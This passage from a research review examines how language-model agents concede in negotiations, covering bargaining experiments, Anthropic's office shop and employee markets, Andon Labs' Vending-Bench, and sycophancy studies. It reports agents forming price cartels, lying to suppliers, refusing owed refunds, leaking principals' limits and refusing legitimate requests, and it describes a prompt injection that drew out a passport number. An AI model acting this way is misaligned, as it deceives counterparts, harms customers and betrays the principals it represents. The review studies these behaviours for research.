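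The index ran from 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini as a seller to 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer. Shah and colleagues interpret the lower figure to mean that the buyer gives way too early. But that buyer typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, while the "rigid" GPT-4o-mini seller typically gave up the whole surplus. Human buyers had the highest index of any buyers and paid the most.

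A likely explanation is that all four models' buyers kept their offers close to $225,000. When a buyer starts low and barely moves, the offers form a nearly flat line, which the formula can score low even though the buyer has conceded almost nothing. The sellers' scores are no better a guide to concession, because they are all fairly close to the human figure while the sellers' shares range from nothing to half.

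It is also odd that the buyers of all four models settled on the seller's secret limit of $225,000. Sellers often disclosed it in conversation, and some offered it early when they could only send numbers. But $225,000 is also an obvious round figure for a buyer to try when the asking price is $240,000. If buyers reached the limit that way, their success was partly luck in how the researchers set the limits.

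The models differed more clearly when Shah and colleagues varied each side's outside options and time pressure. With full details about the house, pairs of GPT-4.1-nano agents had a median price of $235,000 in five of the six variants, which means the buyer conceded the entire bargaining range. Pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents settled at $225,000 in all six, so there the seller conceded all of it. o4-mini's price was $235,000 when the buyer had the stronger position, the reverse of what bargaining power should produce.

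These results don't fit a general tendency to concede. In any price bargain, one side's loss is the other's gain, so a model that plays both roles can look soft in one and tough in the other. The small models did make more lopsided deals than people. People typically reached an even split in the basic version, while the models often ended at one limit or the other, regardless of which side that favoured.

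### GPT-5 against business students

Negotiations between people and a model avoid the problem of one copy of the model receiving what another copy gives away. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school negotiated against GPT-5. Each side had private instructions and a way to score every possible deal, and the talks lasted at most six rounds.

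In the first case, *Main Street*, students in class played the seller of a property and negotiated its price with GPT-5, the buyer. In a balanced set of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. It worked alone in some negotiations, and in others it had software that tracked the student's likely preferences and planned each round. GPT-5 beat the students significantly either way, and the software made no significant difference.

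In the second case, *Top Talent*, the students negotiated a job offer with seven terms against GPT-5 as a final assignment. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the extra software. Students and GPT-5 each played both recruiter and candidate. In 40 completed deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus. Chance could easily produce that lead, so the data don't show that either side is better, but 40 deals are also too few to show that the two are equal.

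These results are the best evidence against the idea that language models must be weak negotiators. GPT-5 got more than trained students on price and did about as well as they did when there were terms to trade. In the price case, though, the students never played the buyer. Liang and Xu found that buyers running on Alibaba's models took 70% of the surplus from copies of themselves, so a role can produce a gap this large even between equally skilled negotiators. Students never played *Main Street* against each other, so we don't know whether its buyers usually get the better deal.

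The role probably doesn't explain everything. Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had models bargain against each other over a different price, with each model taking both roles, and GPT-5 without the extra software clearly won.

Other models compared less well with people. In a third case, *SnyderMed*, 23 pairs of students negotiated another job offer with several terms, and each model negotiated it with a copy of itself. The student pairs averaged 0.874 for joint gain, where higher is better. Without extra software, GPT-5 averaged 0.960, but Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800), GPT-4.1 (0.805) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.754) all scored significantly below the students. With the extra software, no model was significantly worse than the students.

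A low score here means that the pair missed trades that would have helped both sides, not that either agent was too generous.

The choice of models also matters. Zhu, Cui and colleagues narrowed 326 models to 13, and one of their screening tests required a model to walk away reliably when no worthwhile deal existed. That test would have removed many of the models most prone to giving too much. Even so, some of the 13 occasionally agreed to terms worse than walking away. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 stayed within its limit 95.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5% and GPT-4.1 97.8%.

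### Conceding less or bargaining better

The chip game is the only one of these comparisons that scored the offers themselves. It supports the claim that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro conceded more in their offers than people did under the same rules. Both models date from 2024, and they played with short prompts and no conversation. They also played only against themselves, so the game doesn't measure how much value a principal would have lost if the models had made those offers to a person.

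The house sale supports a narrower claim about results. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers typically ended with none of the surplus, while human sellers kept half. But the buyers in those negotiations were the same models, and these buyers did better than human buyers.

*PieArena* tests overall skill. A negotiator can take 60% of the surplus by opening high and then conceding freely, as o3 did when it sold goods in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. Having seven terms leaves even more room for this, because a recruiter might give way on the start date for nothing and make up for it with a tough opening offer on salary. GPT-5's share of the surplus shows it wasn't losing badly on balance, but not how many of its concessions brought a return, or whether the students made more of them.

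Researchers could answer the question using the records of those negotiations. Zhu, Cui and colleagues collected 167 sessions involving people, and they know what every possible contract was worth to each side. Researchers would have to extract the offers from the written messages, then add up what each side gave away and got back over the whole negotiation. If GPT-5 gave up less without a return than the students did, it would be a counterexample to the claim about concessions as well as the claim about skill. If it gave up just as much without a return and still took the larger share on price, its advantage would have to come from something else, such as its opening offers.

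## What have agents given away in shops and markets?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed what every term was worth to each side. A real shop has no such fixed values, and its customers can ask for anything and, if refused, come back the next day and ask again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run several shops and markets with its own employees, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has run simulated ones. The real-world cases all used Claude agents, so they are weak evidence about models from other companies.

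### An office shop in 2025

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Its prompt included an instruction to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

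Customers talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away for free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which removes the whole profit on an item that costs the shop $3 and sells for $4. When an employee pointed out that "99%" of its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent agreed that this was an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

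Anthropic reports no return for any of these concessions, and any goodwill they earned did not stop the shop from losing money.

The agent's losses on tungsten cubes are harder to classify. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent started quoting prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. It then sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. If its first quote was already below cost, the agent set a bad opening price rather than making a concession, and customers may not have pressed it at all.

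A shop can have good reasons to sell below cost. Once stock is on the shelf, the money spent on it is gone, so the shop's reservation price is whatever another buyer would pay. That hardly justifies selling the cubes at a loss, since employees were keen to buy them.

The agent seems to have been a poor shopkeeper in general, as well as too willing to make concessions. Some of its mistakes lost money without doing anyone a favour. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Eagerness to please can't explain this, because accepting would have pleased the customer and made the shop about $85. The agent also raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

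Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests, and it also blamed weak prompts and tools. The sale of the cubes below cost fits the explanation about tools, because the agent might have avoided it if it could see its costs. It is less clear why the discount codes returned. The agent may have been unable to refuse people, or it may have lost track of its own decision, since its full history was too long for it to process and it relied on notes instead.

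### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had customer-tracking software, a better web search, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its quotes went up, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

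Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager named Seymour Cash, a second agent running on the same model. The manager's rules required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited margins below 50%. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund can cost much more than a discount. On a $4 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $1 and a full refund costs $4. If discounts were typically 25% and refunds were full, the shop lost more on the extra refunds than it saved by giving fewer discounts, provided it had started with more than one refund for every ten discounts. Anthropic doesn't give the starting numbers. Some refunds may also have been for goods that never arrived, in which case the shop owed the money and conceded nothing. Still, the 80% figure overstates the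 drop in what the shop gave away.

The manager turned down more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager, and credits the compulsory price checks instead, along with better prompts. It also notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests rather than firmer refusals.

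The employees who kept trying found new things to ask for. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of its estimates. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, and the customer would pay it if the price was lower. At a market price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Even with a fair forecast, which would make gains and losses equally likely, the shop would have been insuring the customer against a price rise for free. The deal collapsed only because another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

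Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent had started with $1,000, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes purchases that drove it into financial ruin. Neither account separates the results of the two setups, so it is unclear how much the second-phase improvements helped against determined customers. The giveaways do suggest that the agent's better results in Anthropic's office depended partly on who its customers were.

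### An employee market with stronger and weaker agents

The shop agent faced people who enjoyed outwitting it, but in Project Deal, also in December 2025, Claude agents acted for both the buyer and the seller. Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded real belongings on Slack without consulting them again.

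Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The real market was one of the all-Opus copies, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The estimates are based on 782 deals. The average price was about $20, so each gap is roughly an eighth of the price. If the model made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers.

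Some raw averages exaggerate the difference between the models. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, probably because the two kinds of pair traded different goods.

The price gap alone doesn't show that Haiku conceded more. In Anthropic's example of a lab-grown ruby, the Opus seller asked $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. The Haiku seller asked $40 and came down to $35.

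| Part of the $30 difference | Amount |
|---|---|
| Haiku's lower asking price | $20 |
| Competing bids that raised the price for Opus | $5 |
| Haiku's concession | $5 |

Both agents worked from the same interview with the same owner, so Haiku seems to have chosen the lower opening price itself. It lost four times as much from that low opening as from its later concessions. Similarly, in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 did best as a seller mainly because it opened high.

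The sale of a broken folding bike is an example of a compensated concession when only the price is at stake. The Opus seller asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller lowered its price by $10, and the buyer's agent raised its offer by $10 in return. The buyer's agent had carelessly advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, but it still paid much less. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same person, the price was $38. Haiku may have conceded heavily from a similar asking price or asked for far less in the first place.

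The Slack records contain each agent's first and final prices, so Anthropic could work out how much of the average $2.68 comes from lower opening prices and how much from later cuts. One result suggests that opening prices matter. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant.

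Haiku's worse terms don't seem to have brought more deals for the people it represented, since those represented by Opus completed about two more each. Anthropic cautions that Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, in which case its price estimates overstate Opus's bargaining advantage.

### Principals who did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets and asked them to rate the deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not significant.

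Opus represented 28 participants in one of the mixed markets, and Haiku represented them in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but a sample of 28 is too small to show that they were indifferent. At least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if two-thirds of all such people preferred the Opus results, a test of this size would fail to detect that preference more often than not.

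The participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, and getting the right book or chair probably matters more to most people than saving $2.50 on it. The fairness ratings are better evidence, because they concern individual deals and the participants could see the other markets' prices. In an ordinary market, someone whose agent sold a ruby for $35 would see only that deal and wouldn't learn that another agent could have got $65.

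An agent that accepts a low price may still be representing its principal well. One participant told Claude that, since the market would be with coworkers, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." This person may have wanted Claude to concede a few dollars. The agent in the office shop had no such permission, because its instructions mentioned only profit.

### Swapping books on a five-minute interview

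Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on a trading floor to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Any gain from giving up a book therefore had to come mainly from getting a better one.

To test how well the agents knew the participants they represented, Anthropic asked each participant to rank ten books and compared the result with the agent's ranking. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45 on average, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants.

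An agent that misunderstands its principal's preferences can give value away without conceding anything by its own ranking. For example, it might swap a book its principal would rank third for one the principal would rank sixth because it has their order reversed. The principal loses three places and gets nothing in return, but scoring the agent's offers by its own priorities, as Cosentino and colleagues did, would miss the loss. Their agents received their exact priorities in the prompt, so a loss in the car sale had to come from the bargaining or the rules. An agent that sells someone's old furniture after a short conversation with them could also lose value by misunderstanding what they want.

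Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The re-runs are better evidence than Project Deal's four markets, which tried each combination of models only twice.

### Price agreements in a simulated market

Andon Labs' simulations look like the opposite of the office shop. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. It buys from simulated suppliers who may try to exploit it, and has to deal with late deliveries and bankrupt wholesalers. In a second version, the arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

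In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in the arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Knowing that they would compete on the same busy street, the models began to coordinate their prices. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in total, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

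In an agreement like this, rivals exchange concessions by each giving up the chance to undercut the other. Suppose that two machines sell 100 bottles of water a week between them, that each bottle costs $1, and that both agents agree to charge $3. Each sells 50 bottles and makes $100, and customers pay more than they would if the agents competed. If one agent then charges $2.80 and draws 80 of the customers, it makes $144 and the other makes $40. The agent that kept to $3 has made a concession and received none in return.

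Opus 5, the model that broke the most agreements, came second in the arena. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, gives the balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure for a different test, in which Opus 5 ran a business alone. It had no rivals to make agreements with in that test, so the figure doesn't show that breaking agreements paid off.

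Opus 5's solo score was a record at the time, but it beat Claude Opus 4.7's average of $10,937 by only $245. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra has since passed both with $15,515.

The count of 11 broken agreements is also hard to interpret without the total number of agreements made, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

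### Bargaining with simulated suppliers

Agents' dealings with suppliers are more relevant to concessions than their dealings with rivals, because they involve ordinary bargaining over price. The older models did concede to suppliers. Futurism quotes Andon Labs' observation that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and tended to overpay, in one case paying $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink.

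The models of September 2026 bargained much harder, partly by lying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. The simulated suppliers conceded, and the agent gave them nothing of value in return.

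This table gives the average balances from solo runs and the conduct that Andon Labs reports.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
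| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The highest earner told no lies, so a model can do well at this task without deceiving anyone. The balances don't measure concessions, because they also depend on what the agent stocks, how it prices its goods and whether it keeps track of deliveries. An agent could overpay a few suppliers and still finish near the top.

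Refunds offer the closest thing to a direct comparison between the simulation and the office shop. The manager agent in the office shop tripled the number of refunds, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused them in the simulation. Refusing a customer who is owed money isn't a sign of good bargaining, but these agents were clearly not giving in to whoever complained.

### Why the behaviour changed

The office shop and the arena differ in almost everything, so these cases don't show that models progressed from soft negotiators in 2025 to ruthless ones in 2026.

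| | Office shop, first phase | Arena, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Goal | Make profits, avoid bankruptcy | Finish the year with the most money |
| Customers | Anthropic employees on Slack | Simulated |
| Rivals | No other shops | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 |

The goal probably explains less than it seems to, because the office agent was also told to make a profit and still gave away tungsten cubes. However, it had no competitors and no ranking to win, and it spent its days chatting with people who asked for favours. In the arena, agents competed with other shops on the same street and lost a sale whenever a customer bought from a rival.

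There is better evidence that the counterpart affects how much an agent concedes. Discounts in the office fell partly because employees lost interest in asking for them, and giveaways resumed when reporters became the customers. Simulated customers don't keep inventing reasons why they deserve free goods such as a PlayStation, so Opus 5's record in the arena is a poor guide to how it would have handled the newsroom.

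The model also matters, since Project Deal and Vending-Bench both varied the model while keeping the task much the same. But Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in size and belong to the same generation, so Project Deal is evidence about capability, not about whether newer models are tougher. In Vending-Bench, conduct has shifted back and forth between releases. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in May Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, tested in June, as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game in July, and by September Opus 5.5 had considered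 collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Separating these causes would take a few more runs of existing tests. Anthropic could put Opus 5 in charge of the office refrigerator, with the prompt and tools that Sonnet 3.7 had, and find employees who are still interested in asking for discounts. Andon Labs could let people play some of the customers and suppliers in Vending-Bench. If Opus 5 then gave away the stock, the likelier explanation would be the counterpart rather than the model. The reverse would be true if it held its prices in the office too.

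## Is it sycophancy towards the other side?

Chatbots may bargain weakly because developers train them to be agreeable. Training relies partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that a model trained this way may concede early or accept the counterpart's framing, whether or not that is good strategy. Anthropic suspected something similar of the model that ran its office shop.

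Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments don't test this explanation. In the main one, two copies of a model divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent got 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other got the reverse. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300 points, or 75% of the maximum. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 negotiations in each condition. Their deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum when they bargained in free conversation. A formal procedure for making offers raised Llama 4 Scout's average to 83.5% but hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's.

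Averages near 75% are consistent with Albayaydh and Zhao's interpretation that the agents split things evenly because it sounds fair. But joint totals can hide transfers, as in the chip game. If one agent hands over all of both goods, the total is 300 points, the same as for an even split. The researchers designed software to flag any offer that was worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, which could have helped them start counting concessions, but their results don't include that count.

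Their other experiments are less relevant to this question. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B did so once. Nobody argues with the bidder in such an auction, so it has nobody to defer to. In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their experiments don't directly test the sycophancy explanation, and that separating a sycophantic concession from a reasoning error would take a dedicated study.

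### How training can increase agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the second stage, in which each answer's probability changes like this:

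new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and 20% of the model's answers agree with it before training. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting answer, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, the share falls to 8% with β = 1.

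Real answers of each kind vary in score, and Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, training has no agreement to amplify.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This increased agreement on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the others.

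For this mechanism to explain soft bargaining, conceding replies would have to score higher than firm ones. Shapira and colleagues studied factual questions, so their results don't settle this. A rater who reads a seller's reply from the buyer's point of view may like a concession, while one who imagines having hired the seller's agent may prefer a firm answer. Researchers could use the same method to check, writing 64 conceding and 64 firm replies to a buyer's demand and scoring them with the same reward models.

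### The counterpart is not the user

Sycophancy research is mostly about deference to users. Shapira and colleagues, for example, define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed. A negotiating agent's user is its principal, and the counterpart is a stranger with conflicting interests. Sycophancy towards the principal alone would favor hard bargaining. Sycophancy can therefore explain concessions to the counterpart only if the agent defers to whoever is speaking to it.

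Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, treat "capitulation", or abandoning the principal's position under pressure, as a form of sycophancy, and say that the same effect of RLHF is the root cause of both. In their example, an agent selling a used car for someone who wants at least $12,000 agrees when the buyer says "Take $11,500 or I walk". Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

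A model could defer to its counterpart because of how developers connect it to the negotiation. Chat models distinguish between a system message, which usually holds the developer's instructions, and messages from the user. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, the principal's goals go in the system message and the counterpart's offers arrive as user messages. If training has taught the model to agree with whoever writes the user messages, it would tend to agree with the counterpart in this setup.

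Models also change their answers in response to other models. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a study of debates between language models, agents sometimes dropped a correct answer after reading what the others had written. A prompt that rewarded being correct over agreeing didn't reduce the number of these switches. Either the prompt was too weak to overcome sycophancy or the agents were switching for another reason, such as finding the other arguments convincing. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites other work in which deference between agents led to premature agreement. Debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, though, so listening to each other makes more sense for them than for a buyer and a seller.

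Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, provide evidence against the idea that models defer to whoever is speaking. They tested seven models as customer-support agents for an invented company whose policy allowed account changes only for verified customers. Simulated customers without valid verification pressed for a change by claiming authority, saying that others agreed, citing sources or repeating themselves. Five of the seven models neither made the change nor claimed to have made it in any of their 960 such conversations each. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, gave up correct answers to factual questions in at least 96% of conversations when a user pushed back, so a model that defers on facts doesn't necessarily take actions that harm the party it represents.

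However, the support agents had a simple rule to follow. Negotiators get a limit and have to use their own judgement above it, which leaves much more room for deference.

Li and Shi also found failures other than yielding. They tested 13 models on a benchmark in which the agent talks separately with its principal and a counterpart. Three models, including GPT-5, harmed the principal in more than half the runs, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. If training makes models defer to whoever is speaking, these three should have been more accommodating, at least to their own principals. Nine others did harm in at most 20% of runs, with leaks and excessive refusals contributing about equally. Li and Shi break down harm into leaks and refusals but don't include capitulation, so their results can't show how often agents conceded on price.

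### Pressure that carries no information

If deference to the counterpart explains the concessions, an agent should yield more when the counterpart adds social pressure but no new information about the deal. It should also yield more in conversation than when the two sides exchange only numbers, and about as much when buying as when selling.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is the most direct test of social pressure. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents pursue refunds, dispute bills, sell belongings and handle similar tasks for a simulated principal. The counterpart is a program with fixed rules for making and accepting offers. Liu ran each situation seven times, once with a cooperative counterpart and once with each of six pressure tactics. Four of these tactics change the counterpart's messages but not its rules for conceding, so a difference in results comes from how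 the agent responds to the messages.

The main measure is "faithful success", which requires the agent to reach a deal its principal would accept if one is possible, and to walk away otherwise. The agent must also not exceed its authority or reveal the principal's limit or other private information. The table shows how each tactic changed the average result for 17 models, in percentage points, compared with the cooperative counterpart.

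| Tactic | What the counterpart does | Change in faithful success | Change in episodes with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Claims that an offer will soon expire | 0 | +1 |
| False authority | Invents a legal or policy limit | +1 | 0 |
| Information extraction | Asks for a private fact or the principal's limit | −3 | +4 |
| Prompt injection | Hides an instruction to the agent in its message | −12 | +16 |
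| Lowballing | Starts low and concedes slowly | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Falsely claims that its offer is final | −9 | +3 |

False urgency and false authority had almost no effect, which counts against the sycophancy hypothesis. The test detected a 3-point effect from information extraction, so it would probably have detected an effect of that size from urgency too. Lowballing and stonewalling did more damage, and both changed how the counterpart bargained as well as what it said.

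Much of the harm from stonewalling came from missed deals. An episode without a breach can fail only if the agent misses an available deal. Breaches rose by 3 points while faithful success fell by 9, so missed deals account for about 6 points of the fall. With lowballing, breaches account for nearly all of the fall. Agents could always escalate the complaint when a company stonewalled, but they did so in only 56% of those episodes. An agent that accepts a false "no" may be deferential, credulous or passive, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these.

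The large effect of prompt injection fits the idea that agents confuse the counterpart with someone in charge. In one episode, the counterpart's message contained a fake compliance notice requiring AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. But the agent was obeying what looked like an official instruction, which is different from giving way to please the other side.

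Agents also revealed their principals' limits without being pressured. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most successful model in the benchmark, was seeking a bill credit and had an offer of $140. It asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless they could agree on at least $145. The counterpart then offered exactly $145 and got the deal. The agent was threatening the other side when it revealed its limit, so this looks more like poor strategy than sycophancy.

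One weakness of the results as a test of sycophancy is that faithful success doesn't measure most uncompensated concessions. An agent with a limit of $145 that drops its price from $165 to $150 and gets nothing in return still succeeds if it follows the other rules. Gemma-4-26B-A4B achieved faithful success in 75% of episodes but captured an average of 0.32 of the available surplus, compared with 0.70 for a careful script. Urgency could therefore have made agents accept worse deals without changing the main score.

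The cooperative counterpart also haggles, so the comparison only measures the effect of adding pressure to an existing disagreement. If disagreement alone makes an agent yield, urgent language may have no further effect.

The choice of models also matters. All 17 are open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and none has more than 120 billion parameters. They include Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss models, and Liu ran them with little or no reasoning before they answered. Faithful success averaged only 38% with the cooperative counterpart, and the four weakest models scored 6% to 8% overall, so they had little room to do worse.

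*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer closed model, changed its financial recommendations under social pressure from fabricated endorsements and urgency, even though it had information about the users' need for ready cash. The task was advice rather than bargaining, and the endorsements and urgency appeared together, so the effect of urgency alone is unclear.

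### Why stronger pressure may add little

Experiments on factual questions suggest that models give in mainly to disagreement itself, rather than to the arguments or emotional appeals that come with it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 200 questions. A scripted user asked each question and then pushed a particular answer for three turns in one of 13 ways, either by simply repeating it or by adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. With repetition alone, the models had adopted the user's answer by the end of 15.0% of conversations. The rates were slightly lower with fallacious arguments (12.9%) and emotional appeals (13.2%). In 84% of the conversations where the model had given in by the last turn, it first did so right after the first push.

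The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict when a language model would yield. Its fit scored 0.523 with all factors included. The score fell by 0.485 when they left out the kind of question, by 0.139 when they left out the model family, and by only 0.009 when they left out the type of pressure.

If bargaining works the same way, a cooperative counterpart already applies most of the effective pressure by asking for a lower price. The tiny effect of urgency would then be compatible with sycophancy. A better comparison would use a counterpart that makes the same offers without any accompanying text.

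How often models yielded depended heavily on the kind of question. They almost never gave up well-known facts (1.3%) but endorsed the user's preferred personal choice in 77.0% of conversations. It isn't obvious which kind of question a bargain most resembles. An offer is like a personal choice because it has no factually correct answer. But someone who asks about a personal choice is asking about their own life, while a seller's agent acts for a principal who loses money when the agent agrees.

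### Conversation and role

In Shah and colleagues' house-sale experiment, letting models write to each other instead of exchanging only numbers changed no model's median price by more than $500. That is evidence against a strong effect of conversation. But the same model played both sides, so if conversation made the buyer and the seller equally willing to concede, the price would stay the same.

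GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also made generous offers in the chip game, where players couldn't talk. A player could still express disagreement through an offer, but couldn't flatter the agent or show disappointment. The models therefore didn't need to hear persuasive language to make generous offers.

Sycophancy also does not easily explain why models bargain differently as buyers and sellers. A model that defers to whoever is speaking should be soft in both roles, but in the car sale Qwen sellers accommodated the buyer while Qwen buyers held back. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer of the five models, but as a seller it did about as well as GPT-4.1. General deference could still contribute, but something else must explain the difference between roles.

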